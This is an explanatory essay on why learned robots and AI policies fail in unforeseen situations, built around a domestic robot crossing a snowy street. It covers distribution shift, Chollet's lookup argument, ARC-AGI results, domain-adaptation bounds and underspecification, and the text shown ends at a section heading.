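# Why learned robots fail in situations nobody foresaw, at home and on the street

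## What counts as an unforeseen situation for a robot

Engineers produce a learned robot's behaviour by fitting a program to examples or to the results of trial and error, rather than by writing out rules. These robots fold laundry, carry restaurant food along pavements and drive passengers through cities. They tend to work well in conditions that resemble their training, but can fail, sometimes abruptly, when conditions differ. Researchers call any such difference between training and use a distribution shift.

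An unforeseen situation, or unknown unknown, is one that neither the training examples nor the designers' plans covered. Deciding whether a situation qualifies therefore requires some knowledge of how the robot was trained.

### How a robot learns what to do

A robot's policy is the part that turns what it senses into its next action. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(A | o), where o is the current observation (camera images, an instruction, readings from the robot's own joints) and A is a short sequence of movements. Engineers obtain a policy in two main ways, which they often combine.

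One way to train a robot is imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements as a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters, the many numbers inside it, until its movements come close to the person's. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on training robots partly in simulation, defines the quantity to minimize as the average discrepancy between predicted and expert actions over the recorded moments. Unrecorded moments don't count toward that average, so if no demonstrator ever drove the robot over snow, training doesn't penalize bad movements on snow.

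The other is trial and error, or reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, taught a four-legged robot to walk this way, running 8,192 simulated copies at once. A scoring rule gave each copy points for moving at the commanded speed and took points off for slips, falls and heavy motor use. The learning algorithm shifted the policy towards whatever scored well. After 250 million steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card, the team copied the policy onto a real robot.

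Many recent policies for robot arms and household robots are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, train it on robot data (about 10,000 hours for π0, a well-known example), and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for one robot or task. Fine-tuning can use demonstrations or the robot's own scored attempts, and Kadam and Parsa identify several projects in which about 50 demonstrations per task were enough.

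A newer approach leaves much of the decision-making to a general-purpose model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes systems in which a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a set of ready-made skills and checks the results, without training for the particular task. Such a model has learned a great deal about snow from text, but it takes from several seconds to forty seconds to make each decision, which is a long time for a robot at the edge of a road.

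"Trained on" refers to the training distribution, which is the range of situations the examples came from and how often each occurred. In simulation, an engineer can look up this range. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), another study of a walking robot, varied the friction under the feet between 0.4 and 1.1. Demonstrations have no such number, because their range is whatever happened to be in front of the cameras. Even the amount of data is often unclear. Of the 43 works on robot arms and hands that Kadam and Parsa reviewed, only 16 gave a single count of recorded attempts. Once training ends, as François Chollet explains in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the parameters ordinarily stay frozen, so a morning spent on ice does not change the policy.

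### A parcel across the street

Suppose a domestic robot with wheels and an arm was trained inside homes and on dry pavements. On the morning of the first snow, its owner sends it to fetch a parcel from across a street it has never crossed. This situation differs from its training in at least six ways.

- The wheels have less grip. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on synthesizing realistic driving video, uses friction coefficients of 0.82 for a dry road and 0.24 for fresh snow. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is friction and g is gravity, so it grows 3.4-fold. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, that means 48 centimetres instead of 14. Those coefficients belong to car tyres, and a small robot's wheels will have their own, but the ratio gives an idea of the scale.
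- Snow fills the step at the kerb, and the camera shows one smooth white surface.
- There is glare. The head of one driving-software company told Smart Cities Dive that low winter sun can blind onboard cameras, and Waymo (2022), the robotaxi company, lists reflections from wet roads among the effects of weather on its sensors.
- Snow covers the painted markings. It also fouls the sensors, as Fortune (2017) noted in reporting on early winter tests of driverless cars.
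- People behave differently. Traffic on main roads slows by 30 to 40 percent on snow or slush, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program*, and drivers can take up to half as long again to get moving at signals. Walkers have reason for caution too: Hippi and Kangas (2022), in *Impact of Weather on Pedestrians' Slip Risk*, compared 14 winters of accident records from 16 Finnish cities and found that snow on the ground more than triples the risk of slipping. Larsson, Berggård and colleagues (2019), in *Gait Speed with Anti-Slip Devices on Icy Pedestrian Crossings*, tested nine people on ice and found walking speed related to how steady they felt.
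- The crossing has no signal. This has nothing to do with the weather, but it means that no green light tells the robot when to go.

### Three kinds of novelty

Grip is a familiar factor with a new value. Every surface the robot has rolled over had some friction, but never as little as fresh snow. The friction range in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* goes no lower than 0.4, and fresh snow would be well below that if robot feet and wheels gripped as car tyres do.

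Naik and colleagues tested whether training on a wider range of friction keeps a walking robot steadier. They trained one policy at a fixed friction of 1.0 and another on values from 0.6 to 1.0, then ran each ten times on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. The robot fell in three runs with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. On carpet the two policies were hard to tell apart. With so few runs, all three falls would land on the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten even if the policies were equally steady. However, recordings of the robot's tilt also suggest that the wider range helped. The paper gives no friction value for the wet sheet, so it is unclear whether the sheet's friction was within the second policy's training range or somewhat outside it.

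A new combination of familiar factors is harder to plan for. The robot's training may well include worn road markings, a slow walker and a quiet lane without a signal, each on a different day. On the day of the first snow, the robot meets them all together, and the right action depends on the combination. A gap in traffic that was ample on dry ground is too short when the wheels spin and the far kerb is invisible. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since six factors that can each be either "as in training" or "changed" give 64 different situations.

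Formal test schemes mostly leave out situations in which several things change at once. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts with a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and sorts possible changes into 22 types, according to whether they alter the image, the instruction or the movement required. It considers one change at a time, which helps with finding causes, but on a winter morning several conditions usually change together. One of its types, a hidden change in surface friction, still applies very well to the street. Black ice, for example, can change the movement a robot needs to make without changing what it sees.

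Other unforeseen situations involve things with no counterpart in training, such as a snowman that children have built on a dropped kerb. The policy still outputs some movement, because it does so for any image. It may mistake the snowman for a pedestrian about to cross and wait until it is gone.

The line between this and an unusual value is blurry, since someone could always describe a snowman as an extreme value of "obstacle shape". In practice, it matters whether the training varied anything relevant. Naik and colleagues' robot fell in nine of ten attempts to walk across the side of an incline when its policy had practised only on flat ground, with nothing varied. A policy that had practised on flat ground with varied friction fell in some attempts and got across in others, so varying friction helped a little on slopes. A third policy, which had practised on slopes of up to 20 degrees,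 either got across or stopped partway and stood still.

### Rare is not the same as unforeseen

Snow may be new to a robot even when the people who built it have planned for it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes such planning. The company's engineers divide snow into a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice. They have driven tens of thousands of miles in such weather, practise losing traction on closed courses, and simulate rare events such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. When a car detects less grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo gives no failure rates there, so the account is evidence that the company planned for snow, but it provides little evidence of how well the planning worked.

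This kind of planning deals with the part of the long tail that somebody has written down. The long tail consists of situations that are each rare but together common. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, described the rest to Smart Cities Dive: "Safety is all about the things you didn't think were going to happen".

In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, describes such "edge cases" as things that developers and simulators have not yet modelled. He also points out that shelter glass is easier to detect when it is covered in winter dirt and snow, and harder after a rainstorm washes it clean. Few engineers would think to list clean glass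 as a hazard. After the first crash, the robot's operator, Serve Robotics, accounted for such cases by changing its software so that its robots slow down near shelters.

Foreseeing a situation doesn't change how a policy behaves unless the makers also train it for that situation. A robot never trained for snow will skid just as far whether or not its makers anticipated snow. But makers who anticipate snow can take other precautions, such as keeping the robot indoors when it snows.

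### Three places where the errand can go wrong

The robot may fail to register something. It rolls off the kerb because nothing in its processed image marks an edge there.

A robot may detect everything relevant and still choose a bad action. For example, its cameras may pick up an oncoming car and the snow, but its policy still sends it into a gap in traffic that would be long enough on dry asphalt and is too short on snow.

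A robot may also choose a good action but be physically unable to carry it out. For example, it may brake but its wheels slide, or it may cross a street and find a ridge of ploughed snow too high to climb.

These failures need different repairs, so it matters which kind occurred, but it can be hard to tell. The companies gave different causes for the two Chicago crashes. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors failed at the same moment to pick up the glass, which is a failure to register. Coco Robotics said that dull light hid the glass from its robot's sensors and that a remote human operator then chose a route through the shelter, so a person made the bad choice. A slide on snow can also be hard to classify. The wheels could not have stopped in time at 1.5 metres per second, but if they could have at half that speed, the fault lies in the decision to go so fast.

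Grid Robotics adds that unforeseen situations can also arise at the interface between a robot's parts. In one of its examples, a grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. A delivery robot with the same fault could cross the street safely but return without the parcel it was sent to collect.

### Operational design domains, and why a home lacks one

Makers of driverless cars limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using a definition from the engineering body SAE, defines this as the conditions a driving system was designed for, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The March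 draft, summarized in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle with a declared domain has to operate safely inside it, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand over to a human driver. A parcel robot with the domain "dry pavements, signalled crossings" would need to detect the first snow and stay at home, but would not need to be able to drive in it.

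Operating conditions are easier to specify for roads because authorities classify them, mark them and post limits on them, so a short description covers many streets. No authority does this for living rooms. *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* (2025) calls the home open, unstructured and dynamic, and notes that most objects in it are movable. *AnyUser* (2026), a paper on instructing household robots, adds changing furniture and lighting, and users without technical expertise. Such users would struggle to check whether current conditions still match a specification.

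A manufacturer can write "indoors, level floors, no stairs", but that leaves out the glass table, the charging cable and the toddler that the robot will have to deal with. Promising that a robot "works in any home" is roughly like claiming level 5, the highest grade of driving automation, but for a smaller space with more things in it. The standard catalogued as iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* gives the domain for level 5 as unlimited.

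### Brittleness

A system is brittle when its performance drops steeply after a small or ordinary change in conditions. The definition includes ordinary changes because they can also be large. Snow alters nearly every pixel in a camera image, but people in a cold city expect it every year.

A robot can be brittle and still have a high average success rate. For example, one robot might complete 70 percent of its errands in any weather, while another completes 95 percent on dry days and 10 percent in snow. If it snows on one day in twenty, the second robot averages about 91 percent, well above the first, but it is brittle because it usually fails in snow. Kadam and Parsa report drops on this scale in tests of VLAs, from about 95 percent success to under 30 percent when testers moved the camera or changed the robot's starting pose.

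Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Chollet describes adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to trick a model. For example, adding a calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. An attacker searches for the most damaging change, but weather isn't chosen that way. A system may therefore work all winter even if an attacker could defeat it, or fail the first time it snows without ever being attacked.

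Not every loss of performance in snow counts as a failure. Human drivers slow down by a third or more, and pedestrians slip more often. A robot that takes 40 percent longer to bring back a parcel has coped about as well as the traffic around it.

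## The argument that learned systems look up stored patterns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that a trained network can only retrieve and blend what it stored during training, so it fails wherever it stored nothing similar. The argument applies well to policies that turn each camera image directly into a movement, but much less well to the newest reasoning models, which in 2026 worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need.

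### Why a fitted curve runs out

Chollet compares training a network to fitting a curve to data points, with the network's parameters setting the shape of the curve. The curve stores information about the points and gives sensible values between them, so he calls the trained network a kind of database that can interpolate.

Because the parameters stay frozen after training, all anyone can do with this database is look things up. An input close to the training examples gets an output close to the stored ones. The curve has a value everywhere, so an input far from all the examples also gets an output, but no example moved that part of the curve towards the right answer.

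The parcel robot's brakes illustrate this. At 1.5 metres per second, braking distance in metres is about 0.115 divided by the friction μ. Suppose an engineer knows only the distances at μ = 0.4 and μ = 1.1, the ends of the range in the walking-robot study *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, and draws a straight line between them. Inside that range, the line overestimates the distance by at most 5 centimetres, which is a safe error. At 0.24, the figure for fresh snow, the line gives 33 centimetres, but the true distance is 48. A real network would fit the middle of the range far better than a straight line does, but examples from that range would do no more to prevent errors on snow.

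Someone who knows the formula needs only one new number, the friction, which a single brake test would supply. Chollet makes the same point with a moon rocket. A network would need tens of thousands of trial launches, perhaps millions, to learn good launch settings, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

His example from vision is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. He attributes this to a lack of sofas in the training data. But the standard version of ImageNet has a category for couches, so the network probably gave more weight to the print than to the shape. If so, it had stored a suitable pattern but retrieved another because of the print, and more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix that.

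Chollet also thinks that some things are hard to store in a curve. A network is a chain of smooth transformations, which suits recognizing a face but not following a procedure with exact steps, such as carrying digits in addition. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums will get nearly all new ones right but keep getting a few wrong, because it approximates the answer from similar sums.

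### Levels of generalization, and two imaginary robots

Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. He places deep networks at the level of local generalization, which covers variations that developers anticipated and that are common in the training data, such as new camera angles or lighting. Broad generalization means handling unknown unknowns within one domain, including situations that the system's creators could not have anticipated. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new kinds of situations with little or no new data, an ability Chollet credits to humans and advanced animals.

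A parcel robot generalizes locally if it copes with low sun because its training varied the lighting, and broadly if it gets past a snowman on a dropped kerb. Extreme generalization would be something like coming home to a burst pipe and working out how to turn the water off.

Chollet's standard for broad generalization in a domestic robot is the Woz test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The task stays inside one domain, but no designer can list every kitchen, so the robot has to find the mugs and work out how to use the coffee machine.

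Chollet's other robot example is a thought experiment in which a network controls a human body and has to learn to cross a city without getting hit by cars. He says it would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, and in a new city it would have to relearn most of what it knew. People can learn this without dying because they can reason about cars they have never encountered.

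The example assumes a network that starts from nothing and gets no help from other kinds of program, which is not how companies build driverless cars. Chollet describes Waymo's car as a hybrid, in which learned perception keeps a three-dimensional model of the surroundings up to date and engineers wrote many assumptions into that model by hand. He counts such hybrids as visible progress towards broad generalization, so his argument is about networks working alone and does not rule out a car that copes with a new city.

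He thinks nearly everything new is a rearrangement of familiar pieces, so a system needs a stock of reusable abstractions ("surface", "grip", "stopping distance") and a way to recombine them on the spot into a model of the current situation. In his account, ordinary deep learning acquires abstractions fairly well during training but cannot recombine them afterwards. He proposes adding this ability through program synthesis, in which a search procedure assembles short programs until one fits the few available observations. A network narrows the search by selecting which programs to try first.

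### Hand-written systems were brittle too

Learning can't be the whole explanation, because programs that people wrote by hand had the same trouble. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called one form of it the qualification problem. A rule such as "a boat can carry people across a river" holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, the hull doesn't leak, and so on through a list nobody can finish. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades writing common-sense facts into a program called Cyc, saw similar trouble in expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. They failed as soon as a question fell outside their subject. In his example, a medical program given a description of a rusty car diagnoses measles.

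Chollet agrees. He applies the word "automaton" to hand-written programs, to insect behaviour that evolution fixed in the genes, and to trained networks. In all three, the behaviour was settled in advance, and he expects them to fail when they meet something their programming doesn't match. On this view, whether a robot can work anything out after it is deployed matters more than whether it learned its behaviour.

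### What it means to be near the training data

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) challenges the claim that networks only interpolate on technical grounds. It uses the usual geometric definition, under which a new input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

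When data has many dimensions, almost no new point falls inside the hull of the training examples. A point is outside if it lies farther out than every example in even one direction, and an image made of thousands of numbers has a great many directions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions, the number of examples must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d before a new point is likely to land inside the hull. The theorem holds in the limit of large d, but the formula already gives about 11 trillion examples at d = 100, and the small colour photographs they tested have 3,072 dimensions.

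They also checked real images from three standard collections. Using 10 dimensions of various representations, 81 to 95 percent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, 0 to 22 percent did. Since networks do well on such test images, they concluded that working networks extrapolate all the time and that being outside the hull doesn't indicate a problem.

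*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, lie outside the hull but not too far from it. Training draws boundaries between categories inside the hull, and these boundaries extend far enough outside it to sort the test images. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the last hidden layer, where a network has reduced the image to the features it uses for its answer, and found that most test samples lay inside the hull. This conflicts with what Balestriero and colleagues found in the learned representations they tried, but both papers reject the hull as a predictor of accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better.

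Chollet's argument survives this objection because it doesn't depend on the convex hull. He describes interpolation along a curved surface that the network has learned, which only requires a new situation to be close to the training examples. But the argument becomes less precise, because it now needs a measure of closeness. A snowy street differs from a dry one in nearly every pixel, yet it may be close in the features that matter if the network was trained on many pictures of snow. By contrast, any measure based on the image will rate a street with black ice as familiar, but the robot will still slide on it.

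### Does pretraining supply the missing pieces?

The web images and text used to train a VLA include many snowy streets, so snow may not be new to the model even if its robot demonstrations included none. Training on enough images and text may supply the abstractions that Chollet says are missing.

His evidence against this comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks it could not have prepared for. Base language models answer directly, without working through the problem first. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers scaled them up about 50,000-fold from 2019 to 2025, but their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0 to around 10 percent. The models had gained an enormous amount of knowledge but still failed most of these simple puzzles, which were new to them.

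That is strong evidence about puzzles that Chollet designed to make acquired knowledge useless, but people have written a great deal about snow. Pretraining probably helps most with situations that are new to the robot but well documented on the web. It helps less with how this robot's wheels behave when they spin, which no web page describes. It also doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform steadily under small changes, as the steep drops in Kadam and Parsa's survey of VLAs show.

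### What ARC-AGI asks, and how the scores moved

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 typically shows three pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns input into output and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average per puzzle in the first version and about 300 in the second.

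The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the player in a position closer to a robot's. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. The player has to press something and watch what happens. The score for each level is based on the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the system's, squared, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 gets 1 percent.

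The first two rows of the table come from the textbook, the March 2026 data from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025 | Base models, GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 | 0 to about 10% | about 0% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 76 to 88% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
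| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first big jump came with o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 76 percent at about $200 per puzzle and 88 percent at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet took this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model. He groups reasoning models under test-time adaptation, along with methods that adjust a network's parameters using the puzzle's own examples.

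The jump on ARC-AGI-3 took about six months, and much of it depended on memory. A harness is the software that passes a game's images to a model and carries its replies back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 percent with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning between turns. The Results page doesn't name the harness behind each score, so the scores in the last column of the table may come from different harnesses. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its reasoning.

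*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger effect on the easier public games. The harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games from 13 percent to 95 percent without changing the model's parameters.

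A model with frozen parameters can do more than look things up, because the text it reads can change. If it reads back its own notes, it can act on a rule it worked out ten minutes earlier. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, works this way. Its agents try short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card, without an internet connection and without training on the test games.

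GPT-6 Astra's approach to the games looks a lot like Chollet's remedy. In a maze game with guards, using a harness that let it run code, it started with a small program for finding routes. It then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and wrote another script to check its predictions against its observations. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

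Chollet's preference for combining networks with explicit programs also has some support from work that started with the programs. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver with no neural network. It solved 13 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.5 percent on the contest leaderboard. The best scores were much higher by December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 percent that year and that the winner scored 91.25 percent.

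The scores overstate adaptation if the models had, in effect, practised for the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. They infer that ARC data was well represented in its training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, and the test would then measure local generalization instead of the ability to handle novelty.

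ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its designers made the private games unlike the public ones. Some of their early results suggest this worked. With a harness researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Practice on similar games could still have contributed to the later scores, but it is unlikely to account for most of a rise from under 1 percent to nearly 100.

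So the lookup argument now fits only networks that go from input to output in one pass. Many robot policies work this way, but a robot directed by a reasoning model does not, at least for the decisions the reasoning model makes.

### Proofs, and a body that cannot wait

Mathematics has made it very hard to defend a stronger version of the argument, which holds that such systems can't produce anything new. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture before its low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company. The conjecture says that if a network has no single link whose removal would disconnect it, one can always choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. The problem was open, so there was no existing proof to look up.

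Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean rearranging known pieces to fit a new problem. A defender of the argument who says that the proof only rearranges known steps would therefore be conceding that producing it took intelligence in Chollet's sense.

The proofs' implications for a robot at the kerb are much less clear. Chollet and colleagues hold that reasoning models work reliably where their training covers the subject and where something can check the answer. Mathematics meets both conditions, and a wrong step there only wastes time. The parcel robot has nothing to check its judgement that a gap in the traffic is long enough. A simulator could test the plan first, but only if it had the right friction for that morning's snow. GPT-5.6's own results are a reason for caution in generalising from mathematics, since the model settled an open conjecture but scored under 8 percent on games that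 members of the public can solve.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are also easier to deal with than streets. Nothing moves until the player acts, and the player may have an undo button. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, which would be expensive for an everyday task such as fetching a parcel.

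When a robot crosses a road, the time it spends reasoning matters more than the money. A general-purpose model directing a robot can easily take ten seconds to make a decision, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres. Slow reasoning is still useful before the crossing, when the robot can stand on the pavement, test its brakes and decide to go home. Once it is in the road, it depends on the patterns stored in its fast policy.

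### Whether people cope as well as the argument assumes

Chollet compares learned systems with people, who are supposed to handle novelty easily. People can solve 100 percent of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but a given person may well fail a given game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level also counts only the players who finished it.

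Crash records from the first snow of the year provide a test on real roads. Eisenberg and Warner (2005) matched 1.4 million fatal crashes in the 48 contiguous US states, from 1975 to 2000, to daily weather records. They added tens of millions of less serious crashes from 17 states in the 1990s. Snow days had 7 percent fewer fatal crashes than dry days, but 23 percent more crashes with non-fatal injuries and 45 percent more with only property damage. The drop in fatal crashes did not hold on the first snowy day of the year, which had 14 percent more fatal crashes than other snow days.

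Eisenberg's explanation in HealthDay's *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers* is that people drive much more slowly in snow, so their crashes do less harm, but they may need a couple of snowfalls to change their habits. He also thought fewer people drive when it snows, though the study did not measure traffic. If fewer do, the risk per journey rises by more than the daily counts show.

Human drivers also rely partly on stored habits, and some die because those habits are out of date. But the loss is small compared with how badly brittle robots fail. Fatal crashes are rare, so even with 14 percent more of them, nearly everyone who drove in the first snow got home. Drivers also adjusted within days without retraining. The comparison somewhat favors people, because most of those drivers had driven on snow in earlier winters. A robot trained only on dry pavement is more like someone who has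 just moved from a place where it never snows, and the study did not analyze such drivers separately.

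## What the mathematics of learning guarantees and what it does not

The basic guarantee of learning theory is that a program that makes few errors on enough training examples will make about as few on new ones, provided the new ones come from the same distribution. Most machine learning research assumes that this condition holds, as *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out.

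Suppose engineers pick 1,000 of the parcel robot's crossings at random from one autumn and find that it misjudged 20 of them. They can be 95 percent confident that its error rate over the whole autumn was between about 1 and 3 percent, even if they know nothing about the network inside it. Pollsters use the same calculation, which fails when the people they asked differ from the people who vote.

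Even when a robot faces the same distribution of situations it was trained on, the guarantee covers only its average performance, so the robot can still fail in snow. The guarantee also assumes that each crossing is independent of the last and that the robot's mistakes don't affect what it sees afterwards, but neither assumption holds on a street.

### A bound on errors in a new setting

Ben-David and colleagues extended the guarantee to programs that learn in one setting and work in another. Their theorem is about yes-or-no decisions, so consider one that the parcel robot has to make, which is whether a gap in traffic is long enough to cross. Call the rule it learned on dry streets h. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, the bound is

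ε_snow(h) ≤ ε_dry(h) + ½d + λ

- ε_snow(h) and ε_dry(h) are the rule's error rates in the two settings.
- d measures the distance between the settings. Take any two rules that the learning program could have produced, and compare how often they disagree on dry streets with how often they disagree in snow. The largest difference that any pair gives is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the error of the best single rule for both settings, meaning the rule whose two error rates have the smallest sum. λ is that sum.

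The proof compares h with this best single rule. In snow, h can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree in snow at most ½d more often than on dry streets, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

For example, suppose the robot measures only the length of each gap. Gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds in any weather, and the robot needs 6 seconds to cross on dry ground but 9 in snow. The rule "go if the gap exceeds 6 seconds" makes no errors on dry streets. In snow, it gets every gap between 6 and 9 seconds wrong, which is 15 percent of all gaps. The gaps are spread the same way in both settings, so d is zero. But λ is 15 percent, because any single cutoff between 6 and 9 seconds makes errors that add up to 15 percent over the two settings. The bound is therefore 15 percent, which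 is the rule's actual error rate in snow. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that training may not carry over even when the distance between the inputs is zero.

With a camera, the robot can follow a single rule that uses a 6-second cutoff on dark asphalt and a 9-second cutoff on white ground, so λ falls to zero. But a program flexible enough to produce that rule could probably also produce two rules that agree on every dry street and disagree on every snowy one. That would make ½d equal to 1, and the bound would guarantee only that the robot is wrong at most 100 percent of the time. The dry-street rule may still be wrong in just 15 percent of cases, but the theorem can't establish that.

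Modern networks are very flexible, so the bound will usually be this loose when the change is easy to see. Ben-David and colleagues had already replaced a cruder distance that counted every statistical difference between the settings, because it inflated the bound and nobody could estimate it reliably from samples. Engineers can estimate the newer distance by training a classifier to tell pictures of one setting from pictures of the other. The distance is greater when the classifier can separate them more easily.

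The correction for limited samples is often large too. It depends on the VC dimension, which measures how many different ways a family of rules can sort examples. A VC dimension of 1,000 is small for a modern network, but even with a million pictures from each setting, the correction alone adds about 68 percentage points to the error bound.

A more basic obstacle is that estimating how far a new situation is from the training data requires data from that situation. For snow, engineers would need many pictures of snow, which they would collect only if they had already foreseen it, so they can't make this estimate for situations they haven't foreseen.

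### Many rules fit the same examples

When λ is zero, some rule works in both settings, but training on dry streets may not find it. The robot in the braking example, moving at 1.5 metres per second, could learn to start braking 14 centimetres before the stopping point, or to measure the grip and calculate the braking distance from it. Both rules give the same distance on dry pavement, so no amount of dry data favours either. On fresh snow, the first rule stops the robot 34 centimetres past the stopping point.

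D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the standard test. In one of their examples, an epidemic, early case counts are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not to distinguish how easily the disease spreads from how long people stay infectious. Models that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

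They also trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet to look for the same thing. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the altered images.

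Average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7 percent. Every copy lost about 56 points, far more than the differences between copies. In this test, underspecification explains why some copies did a little worse than others, but most of the loss in accuracy was common to all of them. Changing the seed explores only a small part of what training could have produced, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so the true range of possible models is probably wider than this test shows.

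D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network that had been pretrained on a much bigger image collection. On images with reduced contrast, these copies averaged 46 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent for the standard network. But accuracy also varied more between copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points instead of 0.8.

### Shortcuts

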